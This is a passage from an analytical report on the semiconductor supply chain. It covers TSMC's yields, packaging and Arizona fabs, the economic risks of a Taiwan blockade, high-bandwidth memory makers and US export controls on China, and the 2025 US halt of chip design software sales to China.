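Tripling the defect density makes the phone chip about a fifth more expensive and the accelerator five times as expensive. A foundry with a mediocre process can win phone customers with a discount, but it would struggle to do the same with accelerators. The real gap is smaller than the table shows, because designers build in spare circuitry. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processing blocks but is sold with 132 switched on. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips defect-free than the formula predicts.

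New processes start out with far more defects than this. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that close to 90 percent of 256-megabit memory arrays worked on A14, the generation after 2 nm. Such an array probably covers about 7 mm². If so, the formula implies around 1.5 defects per cm², and at that density only about six in a million accelerator-sized chips would work. A14 should reach volume production in 2028, so TSMC has about two years to cut the defect density at least tenfold.

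A foundry improves its yields by running wafers, finding out why chips fail and adjusting the process. More wafers provide more failures to learn from, so the foundry with the most customers tends to improve fastest, and its better yields attract more customers. Phone makers usually adopt a new TSMC process first because their chips are small enough to be profitable at defect densities that would make larger accelerator chips unprofitable. Their orders in effect fund the yield improvements that accelerators need.

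Starting production of a new generation of chips is expensive even for TSMC. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in only 8 percent of its wafer revenue, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's overall gross margin to them. The margin was still 66.4 percent, and TSMC had a capital budget of $60 to $64 billion for the year. A challenger has the same early costs without the profits from older generations to cover them. Wei said there are no shortcuts to developing a process, building the factories and reaching high volume, which he estimated takes five to seven years.

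### Packaging as a second constraint

TSMC joins accelerators to their memory with CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the original version, TSMC makes an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. It bonds the processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory to the interposer side by side, then mounts the whole assembly on a larger substrate that connects to the circuit board. The interposer can carry thousands of short connections between processor and memory, far more than an ordinary circuit board could. (TSMC is adapting its packaging to bring optical parts alongside processors as well.)

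TSMC now mass-produces these packages at about five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or roughly 4,300 mm². It is developing versions nine and fourteen times the single-exposure area. Wei said no other company was producing packages of the current size.

Yield matters in packaging too, and failures cost more. A package with two processors and eight memory stacks needs ten successful attachments. If each attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of packages work, but at 98 percent only about 82 percent do. One failed attachment can waste nine expensive working parts, so customers have good reason to be wary of an inexperienced packager.

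Packaging nevertheless looks easier to move elsewhere than fabrication. Intel's rival method, EMIB, joins chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, and it can package chips that TSMC has made. When an analyst asked about this competition in July 2026, TSMC answered that packaging was still in short supply and that more packagers would help it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That January, TSMC's managers had named its own wafer supply as the main limit on AI's growth, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Even if Intel and others relieve the packaging shortage, customers will still depend on TSMC for the chips inside.

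### How much of the frontier is in Taiwan

TSMC earns 72.5 percent of all foundry revenue, and its accounts suggest that its share of advanced chips is higher. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $40.2 billion. Wafers account for around 85 percent of its revenue, and chips at 7 nm or better made up 77 percent of wafer revenue, or about $26 billion. TrendForce's market shares imply foundry revenue of about $3.3 billion for Samsung and $3 billion for SMIC. Even if all of both companies' revenue came from chips at 7 nm or better, TSMC would have 81 percent of the market for those chips.

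TSMC's true share must be higher, since Samsung and SMIC both sell many older chips, though the calculation leaves out the processors Intel makes for itself. The popular figure of about 90 percent comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that 92 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm was in Taiwan in 2019. That figure measures where capacity is located rather than a company's sales, and it is now old.

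TSMC still makes all of its 3 nm and 2 nm chips in Taiwan. Together they made up 41 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 張. TSMC is ramping up 2 nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027. Over the next several years, it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad.

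### The Arizona fabs

Most of the American expansion is in Phoenix, where TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in 2020. The commitment grew to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the full plan and ties the latest increase to a US–Taiwan trade deal of January 2026. At a groundbreaking ceremony on December 4, 2026, President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC said the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

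Only one of the fabs is making chips. The table is based mainly on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the equipment dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Arizona site | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production | Taiwan's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Producing | Since late 2024 | 2022 |
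| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Built, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 | End of 2022 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm class) | Equipment due from September 2027 | By 2030 | Late 2025 (2 nm) |
| Fab 4 | Not specified | Site preparation began by July 2026 | Reportedly by 2030 | – |
| Fab 5 | Not specified | Ground broken December 4 | No date | – |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly 2028 | – |

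Arizona therefore gets each new process years after Taiwan. When the second fab starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, TSMC's Taiwanese fabs will have been making them for almost five years and will be about a year from making A14 chips. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) lists A14 among the processes planned for Phoenix, but TSMC hasn't said when it will arrive.

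The schedules have also slipped. TSMC (2022) expected the second fab to make 3 nm chips in 2026, and it now expects them in 2027. The first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024, whereas TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* puts the usual time in Taiwan at about two years. Even after a building is finished and the equipment arrives, qualifying the production lines and ramping them up can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

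The first fab has nonetheless resolved the most serious doubt about the programme, which was whether TSMC's methods would work outside Taiwan. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, and Chen reports that it now contributes to profits. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. TSMC can evidently transfer to Arizona the know-how that Samsung and Intel can't buy.

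TSMC expects its fabs outside Taiwan to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that would be $5 to $7 billion a year. The City of Phoenix says about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and better will be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete. TSMC was using the same figure in 2025, before it added the latest $100 billion of investment, so the eventual share may be higher. Until the packaging plants open, most accelerator chips made in Phoenix still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

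### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung is the only other foundry that already makes frontier chips for many outside customers. In 2022 it became the first to produce 3 nm chips, using a new transistor design that TSMC adopted only at 2 nm, but it lost customers because of poor yields. Nvidia made one generation of gaming chips at Samsung and moved the next to TSMC. Samsung has since won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla and built a 2 nm factory in Taylor, Texas. It also makes high-bandwidth memory and does its own packaging, so it could in principle supply a complete accelerator, though whether it does depends largely on its 2 nm yield.

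Intel matters most to Washington because it is American and develops its processes in the United States. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, paid mainly with grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government has no board seat but has warrants to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. Intel already sells its own processors made with its equivalent of a 2 nm process. However, it has few outside customers and is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries, so it has fewer kinds of chips to learn from and fewer buyers to share the cost. The government's money helps with the cost but can't replace the experience of making more kinds of chips.

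Rapidus has the furthest to go. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM, and the Japanese government has committed well over a trillion yen. Rapidus showed working 2 nm transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, five years after its founding. That would be at the short end of Wei's range, and the company has never run a commercial fab. Even if it succeeds, its output will be small at first.

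In July 2026, TSMC's managers acknowledged that rivals had money and political support, but said that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust would decide the outcome. TSMC is also trying to keep newcomers from taking its customers. It is discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip factory, with his companies, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

### What a blockade or war would cost

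China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates almost half its electricity from natural gas, but it stores about eleven days' supply of gas. The fabs also need foreign chemicals, spare parts and service engineers.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The largest part was up to $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumed trade with Taiwan would stop but left out sanctions, military escalation and most knock-on effects. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by 5 percent in the first year, and that a war involving the United States would reduce it by about 10 percent,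 or $10 trillion.

Rhodium's largest figure measures company revenue, while Bloomberg's measures GDP. Bloomberg's war estimate also assumes that trade between China and the American side collapses and financial markets panic, so much of the $10 trillion loss does not come from chips. Both studies predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's annual revenue has more than doubled since 2022, and cloud companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres that need its chips. The loss from chips is therefore probably larger now, although the Arizona fab would reduce it slightly.

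How long the loss would last is even less certain. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Wei's figure of five to seven years suggests that three would be too few for the newest processes, especially without the engineers in Taiwan who develop them.

### Do chips protect Taiwan?

The idea that the chip industry protects Taiwan is known as the "silicon shield", after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. The argument is that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

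The claim about China is the weaker one. China threatened Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and it refrained from invading for decades when there were no chips to lose. It held large military exercises around the island every year from 2022 to 2025, when TSMC's dominance was near its peak, so chips have not prevented coercion, though they may have helped prevent a war. American policy has also reduced what China would lose. In late 2024, after TSMC-made chips turned up in Huawei accelerators, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. A war that destroyed TSMC's fabs would now hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, and some in Beijing might count that as a benefit.

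China could hardly expect to capture the industry intact. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2021, two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs itself if China invaded. That threat adds little if the fabs would stop anyway, and it would not sway a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons. In Bloomberg's model, a war would reduce China's GDP by almost 17 percent, largely through lost trade with the United States and its allies. If economic losses deter Beijing at all, that wider loss probably matters more than the loss of chips.

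The claim about the United States is more plausible, and the Arizona fabs could weaken this part of the shield. In July 2026 Trump predicted that the American share of chipmaking would reach 50 percent. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied in TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) that TSMC was building or planning 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States could never match that number. On current plans he is right that the most advanced chipmaking will stay mostly in Taiwan into the 2030s, so any loss of protection would be gradual. The United States would also have reasons to defend Taiwan even if the island lost every fab, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines.

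Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued the opposite, that moving fabs makes Taiwan safer. In 2025 he asked how the United States could defend Taiwan if it relied on the island for the chips in its own weapons. The argument has some force, because dependence gives Washington a reason to fight but also a strong reason to avoid war. A president facing a blockade would know that fighting could destroy the fabs, while a settlement on Beijing's terms might keep the chips coming. More capacity in Arizona would make that settlement less tempting, but it would also make losing Taiwan less damaging to the United States.

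## High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that TSMC packages together with accelerators. Since the end of 2024, American rules have restricted their sales of HBM to China, and Chinese companies make too little to replace the lost imports. Some analysts now think memory limits China's output of AI accelerators more than processor chips do.

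### Building a stack

HBM is a kind of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of nearly all computers. A stack of HBM3E, the main generation on sale in 2026, exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 wires, compared with 64 for an ordinary DRAM module. Each wire runs at an unremarkable speed, so HBM's high bandwidth, the amount of data it moves per second, comes from the number of wires. Connecting that many wires requires an interposer, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor. The makers stack the memory chips on top of each other because space there is limited.

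Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe how high-bandwidth memory is made in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The maker etches narrow vertical holes into the DRAM chips and fills them with metal, so that power and data can pass through each chip to the one above. It grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres and adds solder bumps to both faces. Then it stacks and bonds 8 or 12 of these chips on a base chip, which connects them to the processor. The vertical connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so each chip has to be placed within a few micrometres of its correct position.

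SK hynix melts the solder for a whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, with a film between the chips. SK hynix's method is faster and carries heat away better, which helps explain its lead.

As in packaging, small differences in the success rate of each bond compound as more chips are stacked. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-chip stacks and 89 percent of 12-chip stacks are bonded successfully. At 95 percent, the figures fall to 66 and 54 percent. Patel and colleagues think making the chips causes even more losses than stacking them, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper layers.

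Even experienced memory companies struggle with this. Samsung is the world's largest DRAM maker, but its HBM yields were so much worse than its rivals' that it had only 15 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

The leaders also depend on specialised suppliers. Hanmi, a South Korean company, had a near-monopoly on the bonding machines for HBM. After SK hynix ordered machines from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories in April 2025. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

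### Why bandwidth limits AI

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, from HBM. This puts a ceiling on the speed of a single user's answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). The table applies the formula to bandwidth figures from Epoch AI, a research group.

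| Accelerator | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 TB/s | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 TB/s | 314 |

The 950DT's arithmetic units could handle far more tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, and the chip can do about a million billion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 7,100 tokens. With one user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

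Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of every user's answer. But it also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, which grows with every token, so memory eventually limits the number of users too. Splitting a model across several accelerators raises the limit by combining their bandwidth, but it requires more accelerators and more HBM. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so the chip reads less, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

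Bandwidth matters much less when a model processes a user's prompt, because the chip can handle many of the prompt's tokens each time it reads the weights. The 950PR, which has slow memory, is for this stage.

### The three makers and HBM4

SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) A year earlier SK hynix had 64 percent, and Samsung has more than doubled its share since then, so a company that already makes good DRAM can recover quickly. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reports that Samsung could overtake SK hynix next year with HBM4.

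HBM4 doubles the data wires per stack to 2,048, as Sean (2026) explains in *HBM3E vs HBM4*. Nvidia's Rubin has almost three times the bandwidth of the B300, mainly because it uses HBM4. HBM3E still brought in most HBM revenue in the second quarter, and Counterpoint Research expected HBM4 shipments to become visible in the second half of the year. SK hynix is discussing orders for more HBM4 packaging and testing equipment, to run from the first half of 2027, according to 권's *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (2026).

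Even these three companies find the new generation hard to make. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports cracked chips, heat problems and low yields in 12-chip HBM4 stacks.

### How American controls reach Korean memory

South Korean companies have more than 80 percent of this market, so a ban on exports from the United States would have achieved little. In December 2024 the United States instead added HBM to the advanced computing items covered by its foreign direct product rule. SK hynix and Samsung make their memory with American machines and software, so their stacks now need an American licence to go to China.

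The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies restricting HBM on much the same security grounds as the controls of October 2022, since advanced AI models and supercomputers need it. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 GB per second per square millimetre of the stack, according to the law firm Covington (2024). An HBM3E stack of about 110 square millimetres moves about 1,200 GB per second, or about 11 GB per second per square millimetre, which is more than five times the limit. One exception allows some sales to American and allied companies that operate in China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

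Companies had until December 31, 2024 to comply, and Chinese buyers had expected the rule. Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, mostly Samsung's HBM2E, an older generation. Each Huawei 910C accelerator needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. It delayed the rule's effect by well over a year, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

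The rule also has a gap because it treats HBM already inside a processor package as part of the processor, so a package weak enough to pass the processor limits can still go to China. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described a network through which Chinese users bought such packages, unsoldered the memory and reused it. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

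### How far the Chinese makers have come

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, is China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM. It was founded in 2016 with state money and built on patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but almost none of its revenue came from HBM.

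In October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and would begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable, against about 70 percent at SK hynix. In tests its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, which SK hynix began mass-producing in 2022. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT is already producing small quantities. By late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

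Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. At a 25 percent yield, 30,000 wafers produce as much usable memory as about 11,000 would at SK hynix's yield.

They put the overall yield of CXMT's 8-chip HBM3 stacks at about 25 percent, because about 35 percent of the memory chips work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly (0.35 × 0.70). Perfect stacking would raise the yield only to 35 percent, while perfect chips would raise it to 70. This matters because export controls cover many of the machines for making the chips but leave most of the machines for stacking them uncontrolled.

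CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly with HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and in 2026 ordinary DRAM is more profitable. The prospectus for CXMT's planned share sale does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to change the company's priorities.

Huawei sells its 950 accelerators with memory of its own design and has not said who manufactures it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to the low-power DRAM in phones, probably from CXMT. The 950DT needs real HBM, which could come from CXMT, smugglers or XMC, a smaller Huawei partner in Wuhan. The Chinese flash memory maker YMTC also plans to make DRAM in half of a new plant and to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

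### Does memory now limit Chinese AI chips?

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called HBM the bottleneck in producing Huawei's Ascend chips. Memory looked scarcer than processors. According to a summary by The Decoder, Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processor chips from TSMC by evading export controls, and its own new factories might soon match SMIC's capacity.

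Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 support the view that memory is the limit on Huawei's output of AI chips. It expects Huawei to make roughly 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and the other 750,000 would be 950PRs, which don't use HBM. These estimates can't prove that memory is the limit, because they depend partly on the assumption that Huawei has enough processor chips and packaging.

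The companies' behaviour is better evidence. CXMT is starting production even though it will have to discard or rework most of what it makes. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs complicated their plans. Huawei also designed an accelerator, the 950PR, around slow memory, which makes little sense unless it expected to run short of HBM. The 950PR shows that Huawei can still make accelerators during an HBM shortage, but they are worse at generating text.

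Memory is probably Huawei's tighter constraint today, but the limit will probably shift toward processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Huawei could compensate for scarce memory by pairing each stack with more processor silicon, but then it would need more wafers from SMIC. Even with enough memory, its processors would still be several years behind.

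### The shortage of 2026

Western buyers depend on the same three companies, which also had 87 percent of all DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue that quarter was almost five times that of a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research, and most of the increase came from higher prices. CXMT's average price rose 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters, to 4.3 times its starting level. CXMT charged only 5 to 10 percent less than its larger rivals.

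AI caused the shortage, both through its own demand for memory and because HBM takes up wafers that would otherwise hold three times as much ordinary memory. Having so few makers prolongs it. In the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had operating margins of 73, 81 and 84 percent respectively. Such profits would normally attract new competitors within a year or two, but CXMT, the most successful newcomer in decades, took nine years to reach its first annual profit, after accumulating about $5 billion in losses. Existing makers can't expand quickly either, because a new factory takes years to build. Wang and colleagues expect Samsung's capacity to grow only about 2 percent in 2026 and the shortage to last until 2028.

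SK hynix had sold its entire 2026 output before the year began, according to Notebookcheck, and even the largest customers have had to adjust. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia planned to give its Rubin Ultra accelerator a terabyte of memory and is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB. HBM prices dipped in 2026, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in 2027. One likely reason is that memory makers can now earn more from ordinary DRAM, so HBM buyers will have to outbid buyers of ordinary DRAM for wafers.

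The shortage makes the controls on China easier to sustain, because the Korean companies can sell everything they make outside China. But the resulting high prices are also enriching CXMT, whose revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. CXMT is expanding its capacity faster than any of its three rivals.

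## Chip design software and the American cut-off of 2025

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell the software that engineers use to design almost every advanced chip. In May 2025 the US government banned all three from selling it to customers in China, then lifted the ban in July. Copies already installed in China kept running, so the ban did little lasting damage, though a longer one would have done much more.

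### From a specification to a layout file

A design team starts with a written specification that sets targets for a chip's speed, power use and size. Engineers then describe the chip's behaviour in code, usually SystemVerilog. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) traces the steps from this code to the factory.

Simulators feed the code millions of test inputs and compare the outputs with the intended ones, while other tools prove mathematically that certain errors can't occur. This checking takes up to 70 percent of a project's effort. Synthesis software then translates the code into a network of logic gates, small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR. Place-and-route software gives every gate a position on the chip and connects the gates with as many as 19 layers of metal wiring. Finally, sign-off tools check that signals arrive on time, that power reaches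 every transistor and that the foundry can manufacture the layout. The foundry makes its photomasks from the resulting file.

From synthesis onwards, the software depends on data that only the foundry can supply. The foundry delivers this data in a process design kit, which contains the dimensions of each gate, its delay and power use at different voltages and temperatures, and the rules that a layout must obey. At 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*. The delays matter because they determine how fast the chip can run:

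highest clock frequency = 1 ÷ delay along the slowest path

A chip whose slowest path takes 0.2 nanoseconds can run at 5 GHz. If that path turns out 10 percent slower than the kit's estimate, the chip reaches about 4.5 GHz, and correcting it requires new photomasks. On the newest processes, one such correction costs $50 to $100 million and takes 6 to 12 months.

Foundries therefore start developing the kits with the EDA companies about two years before production. They also require particular programs for the final checks, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Siemens's Calibre. A designer who changes foundries has to start again with a new library of gates, and one who changes synthesis software has to repeat every later stage.

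Design software resembles the networks that Farrell and Newman studied more than lithography does. Designers choose tools that the foundries support, and foundries support the tools that designers already use, so a newcomer with equally good software would still have trouble winning customers.

### The three firms' shares

Synopsys had 31 percent of the world market in 2024, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens EDA 13 percent, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). Kundojjala and colleagues put the three firms' combined share above 85 percent, partly because they include Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. Some individual steps are even more concentrated:

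| Step | Leading tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium | 45–50%, 40–45% |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Timing check | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% |
| Layout check | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% |

The three firms hold 80 to 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). That fits TrendForce's estimate that China supplied just over 10 percent of its own needs in 2024. But Caixin's figure of $3.75 billion for the whole Chinese market looks too high. Synopsys reported $989.5 million of Chinese revenue in its 2024 financial year and Cadence $550 million. If the three firms held even 80 percent of a market that size, Siemens would have earned almost $1.5 billion in China, more than half of its estimated worldwide EDA revenue. A market of around $2 billion is more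 plausible.

### The control of 2022

In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first American control on chip design software to cover all of China. It required a licence only for software "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips, in which the gate that switches each transistor surrounds the channel through which current flows. TSMC's 2 nm generation uses this design. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022) cites military uses such as defence satellites. It notes that the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control forum, had agreed on the restriction in December 2021.

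Much of the software for gate-all-around chips also works for older designs, so it was unclear what the rule covered. All three companies asked BIS to explain how the rule applied to shared software, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). The rule had little immediate effect because no Chinese foundry could make gate-all-around chips.

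Separate rules barred sales to listed Chinese organisations but were hard to enforce. Cadence supplied a front for a Chinese military university, then agreed to transfer the contracts, along with software it had already delivered, to Phytium, a chip designer with links to the same university. According to BIS, Cadence knew or had reason to know of those links. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

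### Forty days in 2025

On May 23, 2025, BIS told Cadence and Siemens that they needed a licence to supply design software whenever a party to the transaction was in China. The requirement also covered Chinese military users elsewhere, according to the Cadence filing in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. Synopsys received its letter on May 29. BIS cited the risk of military use.

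According to the law firm Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), BIS had traditionally used these letters to block sales to particular organisations, but now it treated all of China as a risk. A letter binds only the company that receives it and needs no published rule, so officials could impose and lift the halt very quickly. Siemens is German but runs its EDA business from the United States. In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), its software chief confirmed on June 4 that the company had restricted access while it worked through the new controls.

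By May 29, Chinese customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, though Caixin's source could still access Synopsys's software. Synopsys then told its staff in China to stop all sales, shipments and new orders, according to a memo that TrendForce describes. The company also suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). Its shares lost more than 10 percent in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Shares in Chinese design-software companies rose.

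BIS withdrew the letters on July 2, after China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. Synopsys (2025) announced that day that it was restoring access, and Cadence did the same.

The halt's direct cost was modest. At its 2024 rate of Chinese sales, Synopsys would have sold about $92 million in the 34 days between its two letters. Its Chinese revenue excluding Ansys fell by 22 percent, or about $218 million, in the 2025 financial year, so losing all of those sales would explain less than half of the decline. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute the decline to tighter restrictions in general and to local firms' gains in older types of chips. Fear of another halt may have contributed, but it should have driven customers away from Cadence too, and Cadence's Chinese sales in 2025 grew faster than the company had forecast.

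### How a longer halt would work

Kirkland notes that the letters did not affect software already installed in China but prohibited updates, patches and other services. Most customers now buy fixed-term licences and lose the software when they stop paying. If contracts last three years and expire at an even rate, fewer than 4 percent of customers would come up for renewal during a 40-day halt, a third during a one-year halt, and all of them during a three-year halt.

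Losing updates would hurt some customers much sooner than others. A team designing chips for a 28 nm process that has hardly changed in years could keep using old software, but a team preparing for a new process needs tools that work with the latest design kit, and often needs help from the supplier's engineers. Even with full support, only 14 percent of new designs work on the first attempt, according to Siemens figures reported by TrendForce.

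In 2025 most installed chip design software proved as hard to withdraw as the factory machines Dallas contrasted it with. Customers willing to use illegal copies can even keep using the software after their licence ends, whereas nobody can copy an EUV machine. Huawei has been under American restrictions since 2019 and still designs 7 nm accelerators, presumably with a mixture of old, domestic and in-house tools.

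Cutting off chip design software puts pressure on China slowly, so it is a weak bargaining tool in a dispute that lasts weeks. China's rare earth restrictions disrupted Western manufacturers faster. The delay matters less if the goal is to deny China advanced chips, but the United States would have to maintain the halt for years. During that time, Chinese software companies would face almost no foreign competition at home.

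### Chinese suppliers in 2026

Empyrean, in Beijing, is the largest Chinese supplier. Its revenue rose 13 percent to 566 million yuan (about $85 million) in the first half of 2026, and it made a small loss, according to 证券时报's *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026). A year after the halt, it was growing only slightly faster than the world industry, which grew by about 10 percent in 2025, according to figures in SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026). Stock analysts cited in 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026) expect Empyrean's growth to exceed 40 percent, but the first half showed no sign of that.

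Empyrean spent 73 percent of its revenue on research and development, against 34 percent at Synopsys. But Synopsys is so much larger that it still spent roughly 19 times as much. Empyrean has been on the American Entity List since December 2024, which restricts its access to American technology.

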